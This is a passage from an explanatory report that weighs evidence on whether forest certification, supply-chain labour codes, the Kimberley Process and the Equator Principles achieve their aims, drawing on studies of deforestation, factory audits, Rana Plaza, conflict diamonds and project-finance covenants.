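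Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer (2026), in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, also found that neither FSC nor PEFC coverage was associated with lower forest losses between 2013 and 2023. They separated fires from other causes and compared each country with itself over time.

In a 2011 study described by Dröge and colleagues, Damette and Delacote did find less deforestation in countries with more FSC forest, though not in those with more PEFC forest. They used figures that governments report to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Under the FAO's definition, logged land still counts as forest if it is due to grow back, so a clear-cut may not appear in the figures. The newer studies use satellite records, which are more consistent between countries but count a harvested stand as a loss even if the owner replants it. That could explain the slight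 positive association between certification and forest loss in Dröge and colleagues' models, since people cut trees in most certified forests.

Certification could still work in individual forests despite these national results. About 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America, whereas the FSC's founders were worried about the tropics. Forest certification also does not regulate farming, which causes much of the forest loss. Dröge and colleagues cite an estimate that producing commodities such as beef, soy and palm oil causes about 27% of the world's forest loss and forestry 26%, with farming dominant in the tropics.

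A good local result would also be hard to see in national averages. Suppose the FSC covers 5% of a country's forest, and certification halves the loss there. If certified forest would otherwise have lost trees at the same rate as the rest, the national loss falls by only 2.5%, and a single bad fire season could easily change the total by more than that.

Taylor and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that this method can detect local effects. They found that legally protected forest, like certified forest, was not associated with lower national forest loss. Yet they cite one study in which protected areas reduced forest loss by about 72% compared with unprotected areas, and another that put the reduction at about 30%. If a country-level comparison misses the effect of protected areas, it could miss the effect of certification too. The lack of a national association still counts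 against any claim that certification, at its present scale and in its present places, is slowing the world's forest loss.

### Is the label a cover?

In March 2023 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its media partners published *Deforestation Inc.*, an investigation of certified companies and the firms that audit them. The reporters counted more than 340 certified companies in the forest-products industry that communities, environmental groups or government agencies had accused of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of them held a certificate when an authority fined or convicted them.

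Those 50 cases are hard to dismiss, because certified companies are supposed to obey the law, and the auditors either missed the offences or didn't treat them as a reason to withdraw the certificates. The larger figure is less informative because accusations may be false and the investigation had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether certified companies break the law more or less often than others.

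The FSC changed one of its most important rules a few months later. Since July 2023 it has accepted forests and plantations on land cleared between 1994 and the end of 2020, provided that the companies responsible repair the environmental and social harm. Members had voted for this in 2022, before the investigation came out, so it was not a response to the reporting. The change gives companies that the old rule shut out a reason to restore forest, but it also allows some of the firms that cleared forest to get the label.

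Academic studies also give some support to the charge that certification serves as cover. All three Chilean regimes promised to end the clearing of natural forest but only slowed it. Heilmayr and Lambin point out that anything short of a complete stop could count as non-compliance, although their figures include some years before the regimes began and so make compliance look worse than it was. In Peru, however, auditors used their powers, and the FSC system suspended five certificates between 2009 and 2014.

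Taylor and colleagues report that neither scheme publishes complete maps of its certified forests. The FSC keeps such data internally, but what it releases depends on what certificate holders volunteer. Complete public maps would make it easier for outsiders to determine certification's effect on forests, because anyone could compare certified land with satellite images and researchers wouldn't need to rely on national totals.

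### The verdict by outcome

Certification has probably reduced deforestation in a few places where certified companies would otherwise have cleared natural forest. Chile is the best example. In most other places that researchers have studied carefully, the effect is small or undetectable. The evidence is much more encouraging for large mammals in western equatorial Africa, and repeating the camera survey in concessions that are about to seek certification would help considerably in showing whether certification is the cause.

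Logging practice has probably improved in parts of the tropics. Dröge and colleagues cite work in Gabon that found narrower roads and skid trails (tracks where machines drag logs) in certified forest. In Kalimantan, Miteva and colleagues found about four square kilometres more forest with small gaps in it, which they read as a sign of selective logging. But better practice doesn't always produce a better forest. Blackman and colleagues describe a Honduran study where certified plots used gentler methods but had fewer young trees growing back. Dröge and colleagues also cite research in Russia's northern forests that found as much timber cutting and large-scale clear-cutting at certified sites as at uncertified ones.

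Corrective action requests show more directly what auditors make companies do, but this evidence is also mixed. Newsom and Hewitt found that most of the requests issued to 129 certified forests in 21 countries required substantive changes on the ground. Blackman and other colleagues examined more than 1,000 requests in Mexico and found that most concerned minor procedural matters. Both findings come from Blackman and colleagues' review. The contrast fits the idea that certification changes the most in forests that are not already well managed when they join.

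Workers and communities seem to have benefited, but few studies have tested this well. Zwerts and colleagues cite research linking certification in African forests to better working and living conditions for employees. In Peru, companies are expected under FSC rules to put workers on the payroll with health benefits, which Rico-Straffon and colleagues say is uncommon in uncertified concessions. The best-designed evidence is again from Kalimantan, where Miteva and colleagues estimated that certification reduced villages' dependence on firewood and their reports of respiratory infection, each by about a third. They found no effect on street lights or health centres. Village leaders supplied these data, and the villages were in the same four concessions, so the health results need to be repeated elsewhere before anyone relies on them.

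## Did labour codes in supply chains improve working conditions?

A clothing brand usually enforces its own labour code, whereas in forestry an outside body awards the certificate. The brand has more power over a factory than a certifier has over a forest owner, because the brand can take its orders elsewhere. But the brand also wants those orders filled cheaply and on time, which can make the code harder for the factory to follow.

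### How a labour code works

*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) describes a fairly typical programme, run by the American retailer Gap. Each supplier agrees to a code on matters such as overtime, contracts and safety, and must follow the code or local law, whichever is stricter. Auditors visit once a year for a day or two to look for more than 700 types of violation. They inspect fire exits and ventilation, compare payroll records with the legal requirements, and interview managers and 5 to 50 workers. The factory then gets a rating and a corrective action plan with deadlines, and Gap's staff help it carry out the plan.

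In theory, a factory that keeps failing to meet a buyer's labour code loses its orders, but surveys that Amengual and Distelhorst cite suggest that only a small minority of buyers use penalties such as ending the contract.

A factory can also get its own certificate to show to any buyer. The best-known certificate is for SA8000, a standard owned by the American NGO Social Accountability International.

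Most factories supply several brands, so they must satisfy several codes. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006), a study of Nike's suppliers, found that some factories moved their fire extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming.

### What the audit records show

Nike gave Locke and colleagues its records on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. On Nike's most thorough audit, where 100% meant full compliance with the code, factories scored 65% on average, ranging from about 20% to 90%. Scores were higher in countries with a stronger rule of law.

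Nike measured progress in two ways, with different results. Among the 117 factories that had this audit at least twice, the average score rose from 64% to 70%. Nike's local compliance managers also gave each supplier a letter grade based on everything they knew about it. Of the 763 factories with more than one grade, 22% improved, 36% got worse and 42% stayed the same. Locke and colleagues suggest that factories may have learned to prepare their documents and coach their workers for the audit, without fooling the local managers.

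These figures can't show what monitoring achieved, because there was no comparison group of unmonitored factories. Nike was also raising its standards, which may have lowered some grades. But the figures are evidence against the hope that repeated audits would steadily bring most factories into compliance.

Factories scored better when Nike's production and purchasing staff visited often, even after Locke and colleagues excluded visits by compliance staff. During fieldwork, they found that some of these suppliers were adopting better production methods with Nike's help, which made it easier to schedule work without excessive overtime. They concluded that audits work better when combined with this kind of assistance. But Nike's production staff may also have spent more time at factories that were already well run.

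A later study by the labour relations scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla, summarised in Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, covered the Chinese suppliers of a clothing company and a home products retailer. Violations on wages, hours, overtime pay and social security were no rarer in factories that had better audit scores, had supplied the brand for longer or sold it more of their output. For his 2021 book, *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, Kuruvilla used records from a global auditing company and from Better Work, a factory programme run by the ILO and the International Finance Corporation. A reviewer for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics called the findings sobering, though the suppliers of at least one company, a home products retailer, improved remarkably in a short time.

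### Safety and union rights

Codes seem to improve some working conditions more than others. Graz, Sobrino Piazza and Walter conclude from earlier research that codes may improve benefits, working time, and health and safety, but do not necessarily improve the rights to join a union and bargain collectively. The evidence on working time is less consistent than this suggests. *Labour standards compliance in the global garment supply chain* found that countries with stronger industrial relations had better compliance on contracts, safety, wages and paid leave, but the result was less robust for working hours. It attributes this to the demands of fast fashion.

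This is partly because some problems are easier to fix and check than others. A factory can buy fire extinguishers once, and an auditor can count them in a few minutes. Overtime depends on how many orders arrive and how soon the buyer wants them. Threats against union organisers don't appear in payroll records, and Amengual and Distelhorst acknowledge that audits are poor at detecting violations of union rights.

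*Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights* (2012) argues that programmes influenced by companies concentrate on minimal standards because these protect the brand from exposés, and neglect union rights because independent unions could weaken companies' control over their supply chains. Suppliers seem to be similarly selective. They violate the right to form a union less often than the rights to run one and to bargain collectively, which cost more to respect. Neglecting union rights matters for the other standards too, because factories that respect collective bargaining tend to comply better with them.

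Bartley found a similar division in Indonesia and China, where he studied SA8000 and competing labour programmes. According to Quack's (2019) review of his book, in *Transnational Governance*, he documents better health and safety at supplier firms but little evidence of progress on workers' collective rights. Companies in China found it easier to introduce the management procedures that auditors look for, but also easier to keep them separate from factory-floor practice. In Indonesia, where workers could organise and protest more freely, putting the rules into practice was more contentious but may have changed behaviour more.

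Bartley's explanation is that domestic law and politics usually prevail when they conflict with a private standard. China does not allow unions independent of the official federation, so a factory there cannot fully honour a code that promises freedom of association. Quack thinks Bartley may generalise too far, since other studies describe governments adapting their rules to private standards. But a larger study by Toffel, Short and Ouellet supports the general idea, finding that codes were most effective in countries with binding commitments to workers' rights, a free press and many active NGOs. This counts against the claim that private rules can replace the state, because they seem to work best where the state and civil society already help protect workers.

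Public pressure has raised wages in at least some cases. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied the 1990s campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok over their Indonesian suppliers. They used difference-in-differences to compare foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted regions and industries with other plants, and found large real wage increases at the targeted plants. Profits and investment fell and small plants became more likely to close, but the study detected no significant effect on total employment. It measured the effect of public campaigns, so it does not show that audits alone would have raised wages.

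### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. The Italian certification company RINA had issued the factory an SA8000 certificate about three weeks earlier. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Auditors could hardly have predicted arson, but checking whether people can get out of a building is one of their most basic tasks.

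Seven months later, on 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed. At least 1,138 people died, according to the International Accord (2026), which now runs the safety agreement that followed. The building housed several garment factories, and its owner had added floors without proper permission. Large cracks appeared the day before the collapse, but managers ordered people back to work.

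Auditors had visited some of the Rana Plaza factories on behalf of foreign buyers. The main problem here, unlike at Ali Enterprises, was what the audits covered. The auditors checked things such as working hours and fire equipment, but nobody had asked them to assess whether the building was structurally sound. A factory could therefore comply with its buyer's code while operating in a building that was about to collapse.

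Buyers most needed assurance that factories were safe, and the two disasters show that a recent certificate or audit was poor evidence of that. But we can't judge from two cases how labour codes affect the average factory.

### The Accord and the Alliance

Brands responded to the Rana Plaza collapse by setting up two safety programmes in Bangladesh. Both sent engineers to inspect fire, electrical and structural safety, required factories to make repairs, and required members to stop buying from factories that refused. They differed mainly in who controlled them and who could enforce the members' promises.

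| | Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands, mostly European, with the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI | 29 companies at its peak, mostly North American, including Walmart and Gap |
| Control | Brands and unions had equal numbers of votes | Companies led it, and no union was a party |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
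| Repairs reported by 2018 | About 85% of hazards found in the first inspections | 93% of required repairs |

The Accord was a legally binding contract between the brands and the unions. It published inspection reports for individual factories, so workers and journalists could see which hazards remained. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, for example by lending them money or paying them higher prices. If a brand broke its commitments, the unions could take it to arbitration and then ask a national court to enforce the award.

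In 2016 the unions used this power to bring two cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and failing to help pay for them. Both cases ended in settlements, and confidentiality rules kept the brands' names secret. In the second settlement, in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. Under an ordinary labour code, the unions would have had no contract to enforce against the brands.

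The repair figures don't show that the Accord's stronger enforcement made its factories safer than the Alliance's. Each regime reported its own progress and counted repairs differently, and some factories belonged to both. The Alliance also worked alongside the Accord, under the same public scrutiny, and its members might have done less without it. Under either regime, a factory that refused to make repairs could lose many of its customers at once, and this shared threat may have mattered more than the differences between the two. The Alliance cut off nearly 180 factories before it closed at the end of 2018.

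In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, whose board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions, took over the Accord's inspection work in Bangladesh. An International Accord replaced the original agreement in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan. The brands and unions renewed it in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension of three more. By September 2026 it had 300 signatory brands, the most in its history. They bought from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employed more than 3.4 million workers.

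Signing is still voluntary, however. More than 100 brands have re-signed the separate agreement for Pakistan, which is due to run until the end of 2029, but IndustriALL reports that four brands sourcing there, including Hugo Boss and LPP, don't intend to. Serious accidents also continue. *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a gas cylinder explosion and fire killed at least nine people at a textile factory in Bangladesh in September 2026. One accident is little evidence about the Accord's overall effect.

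### Tests of the reforms in Bangladesh

The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath used labour force surveys to compare garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi manufacturing industries before and after Rana Plaza. They found that conditions improved more for the garment workers. This is better evidence than the regimes' own repair figures, because it comes from the workers and includes a comparison group. But the study can't separate the effects of the Accord and the Alliance from those of other changes to the garment industry after the collapse. The government raised the minimum wage for garment workers in 2013, and foreign buyers became more reluctant to use small subcontractors.

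Boudreau (2021) tested one reform more directly, with a randomised trial in 84 factories that supplied Alliance members. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees did little or existed only on paper. The Alliance trained and monitored the committees in a randomly chosen group of factories, pressing those factories to make them work, and left the other factories until later. Because the order was random, selection effects can't explain the results.

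The programme improved compliance with the law and had small positive effects on safety, without a significant cost to efficiency. These gains came from factories that were already better managed. In poorly managed factories, compliance and safety did not improve, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Boudreau's study provides strong evidence that buyers can get suppliers to follow a neglected law, but it also gives reason to doubt that pressure from buyers is enough in badly run factories, where workers may need it most.

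### When orders depended on compliance

Until mid-2016, a factory that failed Gap's audit received extra help but was hardly more likely to lose its contract than one that passed. Gap then continued the help, but its purchasing managers, who place the orders, also began telling failing factories that they could lose Gap's business if they didn't improve. According to the Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*, Gap dropped more than 40% of the factories that failed two audits in a row in 2017 and 2018.

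Amengual and Distelhorst studied both periods using regression discontinuity. A factory failed if its audit score fell below a fixed threshold. Factories just below the threshold should be very similar to those just above it, because something as minor as a power cut or a box left in front of an exit could decide whether a factory passed. If the factories that barely failed then do better at the next audit than those that barely passed, the failing grade and its consequences are the likely cause. Factories could not easily aim for a bare pass, because auditors calculated the score after they had left, using a complicated formula. The data cover 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019.

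From 2010 to 2014, failing an audit had almost no effect on a Gap supplier's next score, with an estimated fall of about one point (95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 1.6). Once Gap threatened to withdraw its orders, failing raised the next score by 11.6 points (interval 2.8 to 20.4) and made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass. Independent audits by Better Work showed the same pattern. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), the published version of the study, adds that the threat worked better on suppliers that faced more competition or had sold to Gap for longer.

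This is probably the clearest evidence that enforcement can determine whether a labour code works, but the contrast between the two periods is less certain than the headline result. Gap changed its scoring system in 2015. The precise finding of no effect comes from the old system. The estimate for 2015 to mid-2016, under the new system but before the threats, is very imprecise, with an interval from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 15.1, so the effect could have been as large as the later one. The estimates also apply only to factories near the threshold, and they measure audit results. Audits can check safety and pay reasonably well, but a factory could raise its score without giving a union any more freedom.

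### Who pays for compliance?

Brands can fairly argue that they don't employ these workers and often have limited influence over the companies that do. Nike bought less than half of the average supplier's output in Locke and colleagues' sample, and its clothing suppliers often made goods for its competitors in the same factory. Brands also point out that their codes ask for more than local authorities usually enforce, and that workers may lose their jobs if a brand abandons a bad factory. The results from Gap support part of this defence, because they show that a brand that makes a serious effort can improve a supplier's compliance.

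Critics reply that the brands' own buying practices cause many of the violations. In *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains*, a study of Bangladesh's garment exports, Anner (2019) argues that brands pay suppliers less and less while giving them short deadlines, and links this to low pay, forced overtime and the repression of unions. According to Amengual and Distelhorst, Nike itself concluded that its purchasing practices had led factories to break its overtime limits.

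If the critics are right, a factory should gain little by obeying the code, since compliance costs money and buyers choose mainly on price and speed. The evidence on this is mixed. Distelhorst and Locke, in *Does Compliance Pay*, found that factories that came into compliance received about 4% more orders a year on average. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* matched audits with purchase orders at another retailer, which had a strong reputation for taking labour conditions seriously. The retailer persuaded some factories to improve and dropped some of the worst, but it didn't give more orders to factories whose standards rose. If anything, orders tended to increase at factories whose standards had fallen. Suppliers in that position have little reason to improve beyond what they need to keep the contract.

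Brands' influence over prices matters most for low pay, and most codes require only the legal minimum wage. In November 2026, after protests by garment workers, a government-appointed board in Bangladesh raised the minimum for entry-level workers by 36%, to 17,000 taka ($136) a month (Singsit 2026, *Bangladesh hikes garment minimum wage by 36%, falling short of demands*). The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, had asked brands to support the workers (Lawler 2026, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*). The factories must now pay the higher wage even if brands don't pay more for the clothes.

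## Did the Kimberley Process cut the link between diamonds and war?

A country suspended by the Kimberley Process loses almost every legal buyer of its rough diamonds at once, because customs officers in the other member countries have to refuse its stones. No forest label or labour code carries a comparable penalty. A factory that loses Gap's orders, for example, can look for another buyer.

The scheme also had an unusually specific target. During the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone financed their wars partly by selling diamonds. The UN Security Council banned diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone in 2000, unless that country's government had certified them. The rebels then smuggled their diamonds through neighbouring countries, which didn't require certificates. NGO reports made the trade notorious, and diamond companies began to fear a consumer boycott. Governments,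 companies and NGOs met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000, and the scheme they eventually agreed on started in January 2003.

### How the scheme works

*Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), an annex to European law, reproduces the rules. Suppose a digger in Sierra Leone sells a diamond to a dealer, who sells it to an exporter. Sierra Leone's government must have controls designed to keep rebels' diamonds out of its exports. Its export office ensures that the exporter's parcel travels in a tamper-resistant container, and issues a numbered certificate describing the contents. If the parcel goes to India, officials there check it against the certificate and confirm to Sierra Leone that it arrived. Neither country may trade rough diamonds with a non-member.

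Governments also publish figures on production and trade. If Sierra Leone records exports of 100,000 carats to India and India records 150,000 carats arriving, other members can ask where the extra 50,000 came from.

Once the importer opens the parcel, dealers may sort, mix and resell the stones many times. The industry promised to cover this stage with a voluntary system of warranties, in which sellers vouch for their diamonds, independent auditors check individual companies, and the industry sets its own penalties.

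Members check each other through peer review, as described in *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* by the KP Civil Society Coalition (2013), a group of NGOs that monitors the scheme. Each government reports every year on how it applies the rules. About once every three years, it should also receive a team of three officials from other governments, one industry representative and one NGO representative. If there are credible signs of serious breaches, members can send a special review mission, but only if the suspected country consents.

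Members decide by consensus, which in practice has come to mean unanimity. At first the scheme had no headquarters, staff or budget. Each year a different country chaired it and did the administrative work.

The Kimberley Process is a hybrid. Companies and NGOs sit on its working groups, but only as observers. There is no treaty, so each member enforces the rules through its own law, such as the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002*, and smugglers can face criminal charges. Joining is voluntary, but the countries that negotiated the scheme accounted for practically all international trade in rough diamonds, so a producing country that stayed out would have had almost no legal buyers. All the major African exporters joined at the start.

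### Battles near diamond rivers

Conflict diamonds have become rarer. The KP Civil Society Coalition puts their share of world production at up to 15% in the mid and late 1990s and less than 1% by 2013. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, says the share fell from 4% to less than 0.2%, according to Reuters Events. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme formally started, so the share would have fallen considerably without it.

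In *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) tried to isolate the scheme's effect. They divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 km across, and recorded whether each had a battle between organised armed groups in each year from 1997 to 2013. They compared squares likely to have river diamonds with the rest. River diamonds matter most here because a person with simple tools can dig them up, whereas deep mines need a lot of capital.

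They used a geological measure by the economist Anouk Rigterink instead of records of where people mined, because those records are inaccurate and fighting affects where people can dig. Rigterink had located rock that could contain diamonds and followed the nearby rivers downstream for up to 600 km. The measure identified 689 squares as prone to river diamonds.

From 1997 to 2000, 8.6% of the diamond squares had a battle in an average year, against 3.6% of the others. The two groups followed similar trends before 2002. Binzel and colleagues treated that year as the scheme's first, because negotiators had asked countries that could already issue certificates to begin immediately. Using difference-in-differences with 2001 as the reference year, they estimated that the scheme reduced the share of diamond squares with a battle by 5.5 percentage points in 2002 to 2005, more than half the earlier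 rate. The estimated reductions for the next two four-year periods were 6.5 to 7.2 points.

The obvious objection is that peace came to Angola and Sierra Leone in the same year for other reasons. Angola's war ended within weeks of the army killing the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi. When Binzel and colleagues left out both countries, about half of the effect for 2002 to 2005 disappeared, and the rest was significant only at the 10% level. The estimates for later years held up better, at 4.0 and 4.5 points. When they compared squares only with others in the same country and year, the reductions were 4.5 points for 2002 to 2005 and 3.7 for 2006 to 2009.

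These checks only partly answer the objection. Rebels fight hardest over places worth holding, so when a war ends for any reason, fighting may decline most in the diamond areas, even compared with the rest of the same country. Angola and Sierra Leone were also not the only such cases, since the wars in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo formally ended in 2003.

The best evidence against a coincidence is a placebo test with gold. Small-scale miners dig for river gold much as they dig for diamonds, and gold can also finance a rebellion, but the Kimberley Process doesn't cover it. If peacekeeping or better government had calmed Africa's small-scale mining areas in general, the 4,405 squares suited to river gold should have become more peaceful too. Binzel and colleagues found no such change, and no rise in battles there either. The lack of a rise is some evidence against leakage,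 since rebels who could no longer sell diamonds might have started fighting over gold instead.

Earlier studies gave mixed results. Binzel and colleagues report that a 2017 study by Berman and others found no substantial effect. But that study concentrated on industrial mines and used mineral prices, which work badly for diamonds because the stones vary so much in quality. A 2016 study by Heffernan compared whole countries that had river diamonds to synthetic controls and found less conflict. Binzel and colleagues regard both results as only suggestive.

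Trade figures fit the idea that the scheme put pressure on countries at war. Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, found that two countries traded more rough diamonds when both belonged to the scheme, and that the scheme further reduced trade from countries with ongoing internal conflicts. Official figures miss smuggled stones, so some of that trade may have continued unrecorded.

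On balance, the scheme probably reduced fighting over river diamonds, though the 5.5-point estimate for the first few years is likely too high. Its controls have large gaps. The KP Civil Society Coalition cites an argument that governments in countries with many small-scale miners can't reliably say where 25 to 50% of their exported diamonds come from. But the scheme can hurt a rebel group without tracing every stone, as long as it makes selling diamonds difficult or unprofitable enough that the group can buy fewer weapons.

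### Marange and the limits of the definition

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. So if a government's own soldiers kill miners and take their diamonds, those stones do not count as conflict diamonds under this definition.

Tens of thousands of diggers and traders arrived at Marange, in Zimbabwe, after a large diamond deposit was discovered there in 2006. In 2008 the authorities took over the area by force, and at least 200 diggers died. The Kimberley Process couldn't treat the killings as a breach, but it did have rules against smuggling. Traders were moving much of Marange's output illegally through Mozambique while the armed forces controlled the trade. In 2009 a review mission recommended suspending Zimbabwe for at least six months. The members gave Zimbabwe a work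 plan instead, and in 2010 they approved exports from two companies at Marange.

In November 2011, members agreed to further exports from Zimbabwe. Global Witness objected in *Kimberley Process Lets Zimbabwe off the Hook (Again)* (2011) that security forces were still abusing miners and that the military remained deeply involved in mining. The NGO, whose reporting had helped to start the Kimberley Process, left the following month. Its founding director, Charmian Gooch, acknowledged that the scheme "has done much that is useful", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*. But Global Witness also called the scheme an "accomplice to diamond laundering" and cited its failures in Ivory Coast, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

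In Ivory Coast and Venezuela the problem was enforcement. Rebels in Ivory Coast kept selling diamonds through neighbouring countries, the kind of trade the scheme existed to stop. UN experts valued Ivory Coast's production at up to $23 million a year. Venezuela promised in 2008 to stop trading until it had proper controls, but mining continued, and smugglers probably took most of the stones to Guyana and Brazil. Members never reached the consensus needed to expel Venezuela.

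Better enforcement would not have solved the problem in Zimbabwe. Even if the government had ended all smuggling, it could have certified diamonds from a field that its army had seized by killing people. The certificate describes diamonds as conflict-free, and most buyers would take this to mean nobody had been killed for them. The scheme's success against rebels made that description more believable, which also made it better at hiding violence by governments. It's hard to tell how much this helped Zimbabwe's army, which could also sell diamonds illegally.

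### The Central African embargo

The definition did cover the conflict in the Central African Republic. In 2013 a coalition of rebel groups overthrew the government there, and the Kimberley Process suspended the country's diamond exports. In 2016 it allowed exports to resume from areas that met four conditions, including government control and no interference by rebels. By 2019 eight districts in the southwest had qualified. Exports from most mining areas remained banned until November 2024, when members lifted the whole embargo.

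In *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, the Belgian research group IPIS judges that the embargo failed to stop either smuggling or the financing of armed groups. Traders paid miners less because the stones were risky to handle, and many miners switched to gold, which became an increasingly important source of money for the conflict. Binzel and colleagues found no increase in battles around gold up to 2013, but leakage from diamonds to gold may have happened here later. IPIS, a member of the KP Civil Society Coalition, had no comparison group, so its conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect, and rebels might have earned even more without the embargo.

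IPIS also objects to how the embargo ended. A review mission visited in September 2024, but IPIS says the debate that followed was largely political, with little attention to UN and NGO reports that armed groups were still robbing miners and exploiting diamonds. Mercenaries from the Russian company Wagner were also profiting from the mines, but they were fighting for the government, so the definition of conflict diamonds didn't apply. IPIS doubts that the Kimberley Process will ever impose another embargo if it can't recognise conflict diamonds in the Central African Republic.

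### Russian diamonds and the deadlock over reform

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the argument about state violence has extended to Russia, one of the scheme's most important members. The EU's diplomatic service says in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that Russia produces around one third of the world's diamonds and that the money is helping to pay for the war. Russian diamonds can still be certified as conflict-free under the current definition, so the G7 countries have imposed sanctions outside the scheme.

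Members came closest to changing the definition at their annual meeting in Dubai in November 2025. The proposal would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state groups. It could have covered Wagner if members treated the company as a non-state group. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025), a report by an American jewellery trade magazine, says 30 countries supported the proposal, including every African country at the meeting. The EU, Canada, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine voted against it because it left out violence by states.

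African producers thought that adding "state actors" to the definition of conflict diamonds would threaten their sovereignty, and the World Diamond Council argued that a few countries were holding up protection for African miners. The head of the KP Civil Society Coalition replied that leaving out abuses by governments would lower the scheme's standards. A partial reform would have covered some violence that the present definition leaves out. But it would still have allowed Russian diamonds to be certified as conflict-free, and a researcher at IPIS told JCK that the EU, whose approval was needed, would never have agreed to that.

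The 2026 meeting, in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December, also failed to produce a new definition. At the opening, the World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, appealed for "a decision on two words" (IDEX Online, *WDC Chief*). Afterwards he said he would ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take up the issue (IDEX Online, *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*). The KP Civil Society Coalition said that members couldn't agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war. Members did adopt four administrative decisions, including funding for the scheme's permanent secretariat from 2027 to 2029 (IANS, *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility*, 2026).

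The consensus rule lets any member block a definition that would apply to its own army, and lets members who want a stronger definition block a partial improvement. The scheme has therefore kept roughly the scope it had in 2003, even though rebel armies are now less common. In 2013, the KP Civil Society Coalition proposed letting members vote when they can't reach consensus.

If the Kimberley Process made decisions by majority vote, Russia might leave after being outvoted, taking about a third of the world's diamonds out of the scheme. Exclusion would then be a weaker threat to everyone else. A majority of members also can't introduce voting, because the rules allow changes only by consensus.

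## Did the Equator Principles change what banks finance?

Unlike the Kimberley Process, the Equator Principles rely on loan contracts for enforcement. A bank that lends money for a mine can hold the mining company to its environmental promises without asking any government, because the promises are conditions of the loan.

### How environmental promises get into a loan

Banks wrote the principles for project finance, a way of paying for large and expensive installations. To build a dam, for example, a developer sets up a new company that is allowed only to build, own and run the dam, and a group of banks lends to that company. The banks get their money back almost entirely from the dam's electricity sales. The developer needs the money before it can build, so the banks have influence while the plans can still change.

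The current rules, in the Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles* (2020), cover project finance for any project costing at least $10 million, and some other loans tied to a project. A bank that has signed up first puts the project in one of three categories:

- **Category A:** the project could do significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented.
- **Category B:** the possible harm is limited, mostly reversible and fairly easy to reduce.
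- **Category C:** the project would do little or no harm.

A dam that would flood several villages belongs in Category A. Its developer must assess the likely harm, plan how to manage it, consult the villagers and give them a way to complain. An independent consultant reviews this work for the bank, and independent monitoring continues for the life of the loan. The bank must publish figures on its projects every year. Category B projects face lighter requirements, and the bank decides how far to relax them.

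In most countries, the project must meet the Performance Standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), a public lender to private companies within the World Bank Group, as well as the Group's guidelines on environment, health and safety. The main exceptions are 35 rich "designated countries", including the United States, where a project mostly has to comply with national law.

The borrower's promises then go into the loan contract as covenants, which are conditions it must meet while it owes the money. The dam company promises to follow its management plan and to report on its compliance at least once a year. If it breaks a covenant, the bank first works with it to fix the problem. If the problem remains after an agreed grace period, the bank may declare a default and can then sometimes demand early repayment. *EP4*, by the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, says a breach does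 not usually cause a default automatically.

A loan covenant is stronger than a factory code of conduct because a court can enforce it, but only the lender can invoke it. The Equator Principles explicitly create no rights for anyone else, so villagers can't sue under them if the bank ignores a breach. Under the Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, unions could take a brand to arbitration. A bank may also hesitate to declare a default on the loan for a half-built dam, since its own money is at stake.

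### Why banks signed

Citi drafted the principles after sustained criticism of American banks by the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group. Ten banks launched them in June 2003 and initially applied them to projects costing at least $50 million.

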